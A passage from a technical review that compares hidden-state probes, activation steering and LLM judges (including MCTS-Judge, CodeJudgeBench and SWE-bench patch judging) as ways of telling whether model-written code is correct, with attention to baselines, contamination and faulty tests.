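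The choice of fitting pairs had the largest effect on BigCodeBench, where it accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Averaged over all recipes and models, accuracy there was 52 per cent with pairs from the benchmark itself, 35 per cent with pairs from MBPP+ and 22 per cent with synthetic pairs, slightly below chance. On HumanEval the corresponding averages were 50, 43 and 42 per cent.

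None of these results includes a comparison with a zero-shot judge. Ribeiro and colleagues did not repeat that test because they regard it as established that the direction can outperform the model's own confidence. The earlier comparison used one recipe for the direction and one wording of each question. Changing the prompt can turn a lenient judge into a strict one, so a fair comparison with a direction tuned over 24 recipes would also try many wordings of the question.

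### Programs that differ by one edit

In their second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues applied 20 kinds of edit to the reference solutions. One kind replaces a constant, which could break the repaired `add_odds` again by changing `range(0` back to `range(1`. Others swap an operator, delete a statement or return a fixed value. The researchers tested every edited program, or mutant, and kept only those that failed, 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

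A direction fitted on some of these pairs ranked the original above the mutant in 83.3 per cent of held-out BigCodeBench pairs and 71.6 per cent of HumanEval pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. Ribeiro and colleagues then used it in the original test, which was to pick the reference solution out from among three failed attempts by models. The table compares this direction with directions fitted on other data. Each direction was found by subtracting one average from another, and each figure is a mean over the four models and the remaining choices.

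| Pairs used to fit the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark, failed attempts by models | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| MBPP+ | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Synthetic tasks | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Same benchmark, single-edit mutants | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Same benchmark, mutants and rewritten mutants | 19.0% | 48.5% |

On HumanEval, the mutants were almost as useful as the failed attempts. On BigCodeBench, the direction they produced scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Part of the problem was the choice of layer. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench's own options instead of on mutants raised the score to 32.9 per cent, still far below 56.7 per cent.

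Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging an independent attempt. Another possible explanation is that the mutant direction tracks how unlikely the code is under the model. Random edits tend to make code less likely, so such a direction would separate originals from mutants. But on BigCodeBench, likelihood almost always ranked a wrong option above the reference solution, so the same direction would usually pick a wrong program there. Both likelihood and the mutant direction do much better on HumanEval. Nobody has checked this explanation, but a simple test would be to compare the direction's scores with the token probabilities of the same programs.

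A direction can also separate some mutants from the original programs by length rather than by what the code does. The most common edit on BigCodeBench, at about 31 per cent, was deleting a statement, which always shortens the program.

To rule out such cues, Ribeiro and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrite the mutants, changing names and structure but keeping the fault. Adding the rewrites made almost no difference, so they infer that the direction does not depend on surface features. But they rewrote only broken programs, so the rewriting is a sign that a program is broken. Rewriting the correct programs too would be a better control.

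### Several attempts at one task

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses small edits in a stricter test of diffusion language models, which start from a partly blank program and fill it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It compares passing and failing programs that received the same kind of edit, such as changing `<` to `<=`, so a probe gains less from detecting that the code was edited. For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe's AUC was 0.67 on MBPP+ and 0.69 on HumanEval+. Both are well above chance but lower than the 83 per cent that Ribeiro and colleagues found on BigCodeBench pairs, although the models and tasks also differ.

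Miglani and colleagues also compared each model's attempts at the same problem, calculating AUC within problems, which rules out task difficulty as an explanation. They compared the probe with confidence measures taken directly from the model's output probabilities.

| Model | Problems | Attempts | Probe AUC | Confidence AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-7B | 19 | 95 | 0.842 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 56 | 448 | 0.677 | 0.703 |

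Confidence here means the model's certainty about each token for DiffuCoder, and the likelihood of the code for Qwen2.5-Coder, a conventional left-to-right model. Neither measure needs labels, yet both did about as well as the probe. The probe also had an advantage, because Miglani and colleagues used the same scores to choose which layer to report. With only 19 and 56 problems, the small differences could be due to chance.

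Likelihood seems more useful here than in the four-choice test on BigCodeBench, perhaps because each model wrote all the candidates itself. Miglani and colleagues did not ask the models whether the attempts were correct, so their experiment does not show how well a zero-shot judge would do on them.

### A forecast before any code exists

Task difficulty matters most for probes that run before the model writes anything. In June 2026, Di Cicco tested one on Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. The model made one attempt at each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and solved 178 (40 per cent). The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and its AUC on held-out tasks was 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks in each split.

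Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and a hidden state can reflect how long the prompt is. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. To find out how much of the probe's score came from length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state:

h_j = a_j + b_j · L + r_j

Here h_j is the j-th number, L is the number of tokens in the prompt, a_j and b_j are the fitted constants, and r_j is the difference between the actual value and the line's value. The probe trains on the r's instead of the h's. As an invented example, suppose a_j is 0.10 and b_j is 0.002. The line's value for a 300-token prompt is 0.70, so if the actual value is 0.90, the probe receives the remaining 0.20. Di Cicco fitted the lines on the training tasks and applied them unchanged to the test tasks. With length removed this way, the AUC was 0.842.

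A linear fit removes only a linear relationship, so a hidden state could still carry information about length in some other form. Di Cicco therefore tested three more flexible models on prompt length alone, including a random forest and a small neural network. None scored above 0.657, so length alone cannot explain a score of 0.842.

The signal might depend on other features of the task. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on LiveCodeBench to predict whether a model would solve a task in at least one of five attempts. They compared the probes with a classifier based only on which words the task description contains, with more weight given to rarer words.

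| Model | Tasks solved | Probe AUC | Words of the task | Length of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Length predicts about as poorly here as in Di Cicco's experiment, but a word-based classifier comes within 0.06 of the probe for the two Qwen models and beats it for the third model. Such a classifier can learn that tasks mentioning certain topics are usually too hard. Removing prompt length doesn't remove this information, so the task description alone may be enough to achieve much of Di Cicco's 0.842. Testing a word-based classifier on the same 444 tasks would show how much. LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard labels would be another useful baseline.

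The limit on output length could also matter. Di Cicco stopped each answer after 1,024 tokens, so the model will tend to fail tasks that need long answers, even ones it could otherwise have solved. The probe may partly be predicting answer length.

The forecast was weaker for a more capable model. For gpt-oss-20b, which solved 77 to 79 per cent of the tasks, the probe's AUC was between 0.67 and 0.71, while task length alone gave 0.60 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues also had difficulty ratings for competition mathematics problems, based on students' results. Probes on gpt-oss-20b predicted those ratings with a rank correlation of about 0.83 at every level of reasoning effort. The probes' correlation with the model's own success rate was only 0.58 at low effort and fell to 0.40 at high effort. The hidden states seem to predict how hard a problem is for people better than they predict whether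 this model will solve it.

### Why a difficulty forecast cannot choose between solutions

A probe that reads only the prompt gives every solution to a task the same score, so it can't separate passing from failing solutions to that task, but its AUC pooled across tasks can still be high. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to an easy task, of which nine pass, and ten to a hard task, of which one passes. The probe scores the easy task's solutions 0.9 and the hard task's 0.1. Pairing each of the ten passing solutions with each of the ten failing ones makes 100 pairs. The passing solution scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in 1, so the pooled AUC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

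Di Cicco's data has one attempt per task, so the reported 0.881 comes entirely from comparing different tasks. Forecasting which tasks a model will solve can still be useful before it starts. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which of several models should answer each mathematics problem, and on one benchmark this matched the best model's accuracy at about 70 per cent lower cost.

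### Forecasts and stated confidence

Di Cicco did not ask Qwen3-4B whether it expected to solve each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe is better than asking. The nearest comparison uses general questions instead of code. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the hidden state at the end of a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. They subtracted the average state for questions it got wrong from the average for those it got right, using trivia questions, and tested the resulting direction on other kinds of question too. They also asked each model for its confidence from 0 to 100 per cent, and trained a text classifier on the trivia questions alone. The AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models, were:

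| Questions | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Olympic medals | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The direction was better than the text classifier on all four kinds of factual question. On trivia itself, the text classifier beat the direction for the other five models, but it usually did worse on new topics. This is the best evidence that the hidden states contain information about the model's knowledge that is not in the question's wording.

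Stated confidence was a weak baseline for some models. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUC was between 0.499 and 0.502 on four of the six sets, which is what a model would score by stating nearly the same number every time. The mathematical word problems are the closest of the sets to programming because they take several steps to solve. On these problems, the direction did no better than chance for Llama 3.3 70B, and neither method had an AUC above about 0.60 for any of the six models. The direction was fitted on trivia, so one fitted on such problems might do better. It is therefore unknown whether Di Cicco's probe would beat a model's own forecast on code.

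### Changing the code by changing the hidden states

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states while it writes code, to test whether the model uses the information that a probe detects. If v is the correctness direction, the experimenter replaces a hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and checks whether more programs pass their tests. A negative α moves the hidden state in the opposite direction.

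*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that adding the direction raised the share of MBPP+ tasks solved in one attempt by up to 15.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 11.0 per cent for the 7B version. Subtracting it lowered that share by up to 12.9 and 11.7 per cent. These are the largest effects, so they probably come from the settings that worked best. If the effects also appear on tasks that weren't used to choose those settings, they would show that the direction affects whether the code works.

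Two other studies found no net benefit. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to Gemma 2 2B on the MBPP task set. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Steering with the feature most specific to correct solutions fixed 4.04 per cent of the broken programs and broke 14.66 per cent of the working ones. Those percentages match 11 of 272 and 17 of 116 programs, so steering every answer would leave six fewer working programs.

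Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when another feature predicts an error. They call that feature reliable because its F1 for detecting incorrect code is 0.821. But if it was tested on the same 388 programs, 70 per cent of which were incorrect, calling every program incorrect would give a slightly higher F1 of 0.824. The feature's precision of 0.703 and recall of 0.985 imply that it would have flagged about 98 per cent of those programs, so it would trigger steering almost every time.

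They also changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write the correctness feature into its hidden states. This broke 84 per cent of the working programs, while doing the same with an unrelated feature broke 19 per cent. The damaged answers were often only comments or empty text, so the feature may be needed for writing code at all.

Miglani and colleagues steered DiffuCoder, using random directions of the same length as a control. DiffuCoder solved 43.3 per cent of the tasks without steering, 42.9 per cent on average with random directions, 38.8 per cent when pushed towards passing code and 29.8 per cent when pushed towards failing code. The direction matters, since the push towards failing code did much more damage than a random one. But steering can damage code more easily than repair it, because the same vector is added whatever the fault is, and nothing in it specifies that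 the 1 in `range(1` should be a 0. Miglani and colleagues similarly suggest that a general verdict may be too coarse to repair code.

Steering did not improve DiffuCoder, but that doesn't refute the gains for Qwen2.5-Coder, because the two models generate code differently. Also steering Qwen2.5-Coder with random directions, and counting both the programs that steering fixes and those it breaks, would make the results easier to compare.

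### Agents that edit a whole project

Nearly all these experiments use single functions. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) applied probes to coding agents, models that read files, edit code and run tests over many steps. Two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, worked on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, producing 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps. Silva and colleagues ran the tests after every edit and trained linear probes to predict the results from the hidden states. No task appeared in both the training and test data.

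The best probes predicted whether the project passed its tests with an AUC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an AUC of 0.50. For the two correctness labels, full success and fewer failing tests, a probe trained on one benchmark lost only 0.04 to 0.09 AUC on the other. This transfer is much better than Ribeiro and colleagues found between sources of fitting pairs, though the two benchmarks here are also more alike.

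Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the test result several steps ahead. For Laguna, AUC fell from 0.77 to about 0.55 at 25 steps on SWE-bench Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-bench Pro. It then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60, out to 50 steps. They interpret the lasting signal as the agent anticipating its future edits. Task difficulty would also produce such a signal, because an agent is more likely to finish with a working project on an easy task, whatever it has planned.

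The probes for the current project can also rely on easier cues. Every run starts with unfixed code, so all the text an agent writes before its first edit is labeled "incorrect". A probe can get many of those cases right by detecting that the agent is still exploring. Later, the agent may have just run the tests, so the hidden state can reflect results the agent has already read. Shuffling the labels doesn't control for either cue. Better baselines would be the step number and a classifier given the same text as the agent.

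Silva and colleagues did not ask the agents whether their projects were correct. The judges in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment did little better than chance on SWE-bench Pro, but they saw only finished changes, with no early steps to make the comparison easier. One could compare the two methods fairly by stopping an agent right after an edit, before it runs any tests, then asking it for the probability that its code is correct and applying the probe.

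## Judges that reason before they answer

Most of the judges described so far gave their verdict in a single token or before any analysis. Reasoning first can change the result substantially. The o4-mini judge that Bui and colleagues tested far outperformed every probe on HumanEval, though not on their other tests. Researchers can get more reasoning from a judge by combining many short calls to an ordinary model into a longer procedure, or by using a model trained to reason at length.

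### A verdict built from smaller ones

*MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has ordinary models judge code through separate checks, such as whether the code covers everything the task requires. For each check, the model writes a short analysis, and a further prompt reduces it to Yes or No. The verdict combines the majority of these answers with one overall evaluation.

In one example, the task is to check whether two words have the same characters, and the program compares the sorted letters of both words. That is wrong, because "aab" and "ab" use the same characters but differ when sorted. When asked directly, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B accepted the program and described it as an efficient anagram check. Under MCTS-Judge, the same model rejected it by five votes to three. All three votes to accept followed analyses that had identified the problem, so the step that turns an analysis into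 Yes or No also makes mistakes.

The procedure doesn't run every check in a fixed order. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring many sequences of choices with a limited number of attempts. Here the choice at each step is whether to run the next check or skip it, and a complete sequence of choices is a path. MCTS-Judge tries eight paths of up to nine steps. To decide which way to go at a step, it mostly relies on this score:

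score = Q / N + 3 · √(ln N_parent / N)

N is the number of times the search has taken this option, N_parent is the number of times it has reached the step, and Q is the total reward from paths that took the option. The first term favours options that have led to high rewards, and the second favours options the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has reached a step four times. It ran the check three times, with the full reward of 1.1 each time, and skipped it once, with no reward. Running the check scores 1.1 + 2.0 = 3.1 and skipping it scores 0 + 3.5 = 3.5, so the search tries skipping again. With only eight attempts, the search spreads widely, and the rewards matter most at the end, when the procedure draws one path at random, favouring those with higher rewards.

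### Running a program on paper

MCTS-Judge has to reward good paths over bad ones without access to the correct verdict, so it uses generated tests. GPT-4o reads the task, writes inputs with expected outputs, and checks each of them five times. Once a path is complete, the judging model receives three of the inputs without the expected outputs and must act as an interpreter, going through the code line by line and tracking every variable.

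Take the broken `add_odds`, which should sum the odd numbers at even positions:

```python
def add_odds(numbers):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[i] % 2 == 1:
            total += numbers[i]
    return total
```

For the input [3, 4, 5, 7], GPT-4o should have written down 8 as the expected output. A correct simulation goes as follows.

| Point in the run | i | numbers[i] | Odd? | total |
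|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | | | | 0 |
| First pass | 1 | 4 | no | 0 |
| Second pass | 3 | 7 | yes | 7 |
| Return | | | | 7 |

The result is 7 instead of 8, so the program fails this test. The model simulates each test seven times and takes the majority result. If the program fails any test, the simulated verdict is "incorrect", and a path gets the reward only if it also ended in "incorrect".

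Repeating the simulation and taking the majority answer removes random slips. If each simulation were right 80 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of seven would be right about 97 per cent of the time. But the errors probably aren't independent, because Gu and colleagues found that models often predict what a program is meant to return instead of what it does return. A model that makes this mistake on `add_odds` could answer 8 all seven times. GPT-4o can also get an expected output wrong, in which case a correct program fails.

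### Accuracy with and without a reference solution

In its headline result, MCTS-Judge raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B from 41 to 80 per cent on 100 contest-level problems from APPS, a collection of Python tasks. The prompt in that experiment also contained a reference solution, which a developer would rarely have. The table gives accuracy under a plain prompt and then under MCTS-Judge. The figures for HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in five programming languages, are averages over the five.

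| Judge | APPS, with reference | APPS | BigCodeBench | HumanEval-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 41 / 80 | 49 / 71 | 35 / 52 | 58 / 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 62 / 79 | 61 / 74 | 47 / 70 | 67 / 84 |
| Codestral-22B | 62 / 72 | 43 / 74 | 33 / 52 | 62 / 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 / 62 | 58 / 62 | 34 / 66 | 63 / 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 / 76 | 61 / 72 | 71 / 74 | 82 / 85 |
| o1-mini, plain prompt only | 78 | 78 | 71 | 89 |

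Without the reference, MCTS-Judge still helps every model on every benchmark, but the claim that it surpasses OpenAI's o1 models mostly depends on the reference. On APPS, o1-mini scores 78 per cent without one, ahead of all five models using MCTS-Judge, and it also leads on HumanEval-X. Even with the reference, the difference between 80 and 78 per cent is two programs.

The BigCodeBench gains may not reflect better judgement. Codestral was right 33 per cent of the time under the plain prompt, so reversing all its verdicts would have given 67 per cent, well above the 52 per cent it reached with MCTS-Judge. Reversing the verdicts would also have beaten MCTS-Judge for DeepSeek-Coder and roughly matched it for Llama. MCTS-Judge also works differently on BigCodeBench tasks without meaningful inputs and outputs, such as drawing a chart. On these tasks, a path earns a reward only if all its checks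 came out positive, which makes the judge more likely to accept a program. If most of the programs worked, that alone would raise accuracy. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the judge accepted broken code or rejected working code.

They also removed parts of the procedure, using DeepSeek-Coder on APPS with the reference. Running all the checks and taking the majority gave 54 per cent, compared with 41 for the plain prompt. Tree search raised this to 65 when the reward came from the model's agreement with itself, and to 78 when it came from simulated execution. Letting the model help choose the next check added the last two points. Since the reward is higher for paths that agree with the simulation, the simulated verdict might do nearly as well without any search. The nearest baseline, in which GPT-4o checks the code against test cases, scored only 55 per cent, but it used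 a different prompt and model, so it doesn't show whether the search is needed.

### What the extra reasoning costs

On APPS, MCTS-Judge with DeepSeek-Coder used 2,065 tokens per program, plus the equivalent of 412 for the simulations by Wang and colleagues' count. They report 5,631 tokens for o1-preview and 3,755 for o1-mini. But simulating three tests seven times each produces 21 traces, and 412 tokens would allow only about 20 per trace, too few for even the short trace above. The 412 presumably reflects the waiting time when the simulations run in parallel. The total computation must be larger, and GPT-4o's work on the tests adds to it.

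A probe is far cheaper to use, but MCTS-Judge needs no labelled programs for training, although someone still has to choose its settings.

### Choosing between two contest solutions

In July 2025, *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues) tested 26 judges, many of them models trained to reason at length. In the main task, the judge chooses between two solutions to the same problem, one that passes every test and one that fails. The problems come from LiveCodeBench and appeared between May 2023 and April 2025. In two other tasks, the judge picks the correct repair of a broken program or the correct expected output for a test. The three tasks contain 5,352 pairs in total. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and guessing would be right half the time.

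| Judge | Trained to reason at length | Solutions | Repairs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 66% | 71% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | no | 59% | 61% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58% | 66% | 53% |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57% | 60% | 52% |

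The prompt for general models told them to solve the problem first and then compare the candidates with their own answer. Models without special training therefore also wrote an analysis, but they did much worse. QwQ and Qwen2.5-Coder are the same size and from the same family, but they differ by 18 points on solutions. Self-Taught-70B, which Meta trained specifically as a judge, does worse than a reasoning model about a ninth its size.

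The last column is relevant to MCTS-Judge, which relies on GPT-4o to reject its own faulty tests. GPT-4o was not among the judges here, but similar models scored close to chance when picking the correct test for a contest problem.

Accuracy also falls steeply on the hardest solutions, to 62 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43 per cent, which is below chance, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many top judges got a pair wrong, so the hard group contains the judges' own mistakes by design. These numbers therefore don't show how judges would do on problems that are hard for other reasons.

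Choosing between two programs is easier than judging one alone, because the judge knows that exactly one of them works. Jiang and colleagues also had judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, and about half the pairs tied. Qwen3-14B scored the correct solution higher in 45.5 per cent of pairs, lower in 7.6 per cent, and the same in 46.9 per cent. Counting each tie as half a correct answer gives the equivalent of a within-problem AUC of 0.69, compared with an accuracy of 0.72 when the model compares the two programs directly. The gap is wider for Qwen3-32B, at 0.64 against 0.75. A five-point scale, like a plain Yes or No, loses some of the distinctions these judges can make.

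### The order of the options and the author of the code

Swapping the two solutions changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second position in all three tasks, while Qwen3-32B favoured the first position for solutions and the second for repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. The accuracies given earlier are averages over both orders, so they don't show this preference. Someone who asks only once will sometimes get an answer that depends on the order.

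The preference causes more errors when there are several candidates. In another test, each problem had five solutions by the same model, and a judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct solution over every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82 per cent of cases when judging code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 42 per cent when judging its own.

Every reasoning judge in the pairwise test was also less accurate on code by some models than on code by others. Shown only the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90 per cent of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 83 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 per cent of those it had written itself. QwQ's figures for the same three sets were 88, 72 and 61 per cent. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style or formatting influences the judges.

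The choice of problems could explain much of it instead. For each author, the test included only problems that it had solved in some attempts and failed in others. A strong author's problems are therefore harder, since it solves the easy ones every time. QwQ shows the same pattern as Gemini, so the low score on Gemini's own code is not a sign that the model can't detect its own mistakes. To isolate the author's influence, one would have to compare authors on the same problems.

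Judges were slightly more accurate when they saw the comments and explanations around the code. Averaged over twelve judges, accuracy was 69 per cent for code without comments, 70 per cent with them, and 71 per cent for the author's full response.

### Patches to existing projects

Newer studies ask models to judge patches, or sets of changes to an existing project. The largest is Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (September 2026). Its patches came from 35 versions of a coding agent called mini-SWE-agent. Each version worked on the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. The judges saw the project's name, the issue and the patch, but no other files. Li kept the providers' default settings, so some judges may have reasoned more than others.

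| Judge | Failed patches accepted: median (range over agents) | Passing patches rejected: median |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% (2–69%) | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% (8–95%) | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% (10–90%) | 13% |

Balanced accuracy, estimated from the medians, is roughly 69 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and just over 60 per cent for the other two. These judges mostly err by accepting broken code, unlike the judges Jin and Chen tested on short functions.

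Judges are also more likely to accept a failed patch if a stronger agent wrote it. On the same issues, all three judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. A smaller follow-up with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern. This can distort comparisons. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Claude Opus 4 in the agent, the share of issues solved rose by 4 points according to the tests, which could be chance, but by 10 to 16 points according to the judges.

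The judges were also more likely to accept failed patches when few other agents had solved the issue. A probe that mainly predicts difficulty would make the opposite error on such issues, rejecting nearly every patch. The two methods might therefore work well together, though nobody has tried combining them on these patches.

A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts after about seven eighths of the patches, so Li reports it only as a partial comparison. It is one of the strongest models of autumn 2026, and no complete result shows how well it judges code without running the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tests Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches, though those reviewers can run tests.

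Judges do much better when they know more about the right answer. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether a patch by a Gemini 3 Pro agent would produce the same test results as the official fix, which it could also see. Half of the 200 patches were correct. Accuracy was 86 per cent in a single call with the issue and the two patches, and 87 per cent when the model could freely search the whole project and read the tests, but not run them. It rose to 93 per cent when the model had to fill in a template with what each patch changes, how each test would run, and what follows.

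One case from a harder set of 170 patch pairs shows why the template can help. A patch to Django, a web framework, formats years with `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. Without the template, Opus 4.5 treated this as Python's built-in function and called the patch equivalent to a working one. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the file has its own `format`, which takes a date and crashes when given a number. Across the whole set, the template raised accuracy from 78 to 89 per cent but also raised the average number of steps from 10 to 28.

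The 93 per cent can't be compared with Li's figures, because Li's judges had neither the official fix nor the tests. Even a simple measure of text similarity to the official fix reached 73 per cent in Ugare and Chandra's experiment, using the best cut-off for those patches. The result in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) can't be compared with Li's figures either, because its judge assessed whether Linux kernel patches matched the developers' own, agreeing with people about 90 per cent of the time.

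### Problems a judge may already have seen

HumanEval, MBPP and APPS have been public since 2021, along with their solutions, and SWE-bench takes its issues from public projects. A judge that has memorised the official solution is in a similar position to one given a reference solution in its prompt, which can make a judge more accurate. In the MCTS-Judge experiments, Llama 3.1 8B with CodeJudge, an older two-stage prompt, judged 72 per cent of HumanEval-X programs correctly with a reference solution and 57 per cent without one.

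In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, partly because the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems appear in training data. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), all the frontier models the company tested could reproduce some of the original fixes.

A model that has seen a fix can't always use it. *BenchChecker* (2026) lists 30 issues that leading systems consistently failed to solve even though their models had seen the fix. In 16 of them, the systems looked in the wrong part of the code. One of those systems solved 79 per cent of all 500 issues and 75 per cent of the 174 that remained after filtering. These figures are for writing patches, and having seen the fix could have a larger or smaller effect on judging them.

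CodeJudgeBench used fairly recent problems so that models were less likely to have seen them in training, but models trained in 2026 have probably seen many problems from before April 2025. This can affect probes too, because a model's hidden states may also reflect that it has seen a problem before.

### Correct code that fails its tests

OpenAI's second reason was that some tests reject correct solutions. Its staff audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found this flaw in at least 59.4 per cent. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 problems, since models solve them more often. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the audit was not peer reviewed. It also lists studies of tests that are too weak to catch a wrong patch.

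Such errors limit the score that even a perfect judge can reach. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct, and faulty tests fail 10 of those 60. A judge that is right about every patch then accepts 10 of the 50 that failed. Measured against the test results, it has an accuracy of 90 per cent and a false-acceptance rate of 20 per cent. A probe trained on the same faulty labels could score higher by learning to recognise the tasks on which every patch fails.

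Li checked how much this matters for the three judges by having GPT-5.5 review a sample of the disputed patches. GPT-5.5 had access to the official fix and the tests, but not to the test results or the judges' verdicts. Its verdict differed from the test result on 41 of 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted, and on 86 of 175 passing patches that most had rejected. Where the tests and all three judges agreed, its verdict differed from theirs in about 3 per cent of cases.

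Adjusting for these disagreements lowered the average false-acceptance rate from 37 to 34 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, from 59 to 57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 61 to 57 for GPT-5 mini. Faulty tests therefore seem to explain only a small part of the judges' leniency. However, the adjustment relies on GPT-5.5's assessments, and GPT-5.5 may overlook the same errors as the judges. A review by engineers would be more convincing.

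SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI initially recommended as the replacement and has since audited in much the same way, may have similar problems. The poor results that Kaddour and colleagues found for reviewers on that benchmark could therefore also partly reflect errors in the tests.

### Models that outsiders cannot probe

The two best judges in CodeJudgeBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, are closed models. Their owners provide text and in some cases the probabilities of a few tokens, but not the hidden states. Training a probe requires the individual numbers in a hidden state, and the probabilities of Yes and No reveal only one weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state.

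Outsiders can therefore learn how a closed model assesses a program only by asking it, either to assess its own code or to judge code it didn't write. They can also run the program through an open model and probe that model's hidden states, as Gros and Devanbu did with GPT-4o's code. Such a probe uses what the open model computes as it processes the finished text, so it misses anything found only in the hidden states of the model that wrote the code.

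A model's owner could compare the two methods directly, but none appears to have published such a test for code. Other researchers could run one on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that anyone can download. It averaged 76 per cent over the three CodeJudgeBench tasks, against 82 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training a probe on its hidden states and testing it on the same pairs would show whether the hidden states add anything to the verdict of a judge that reasons well.
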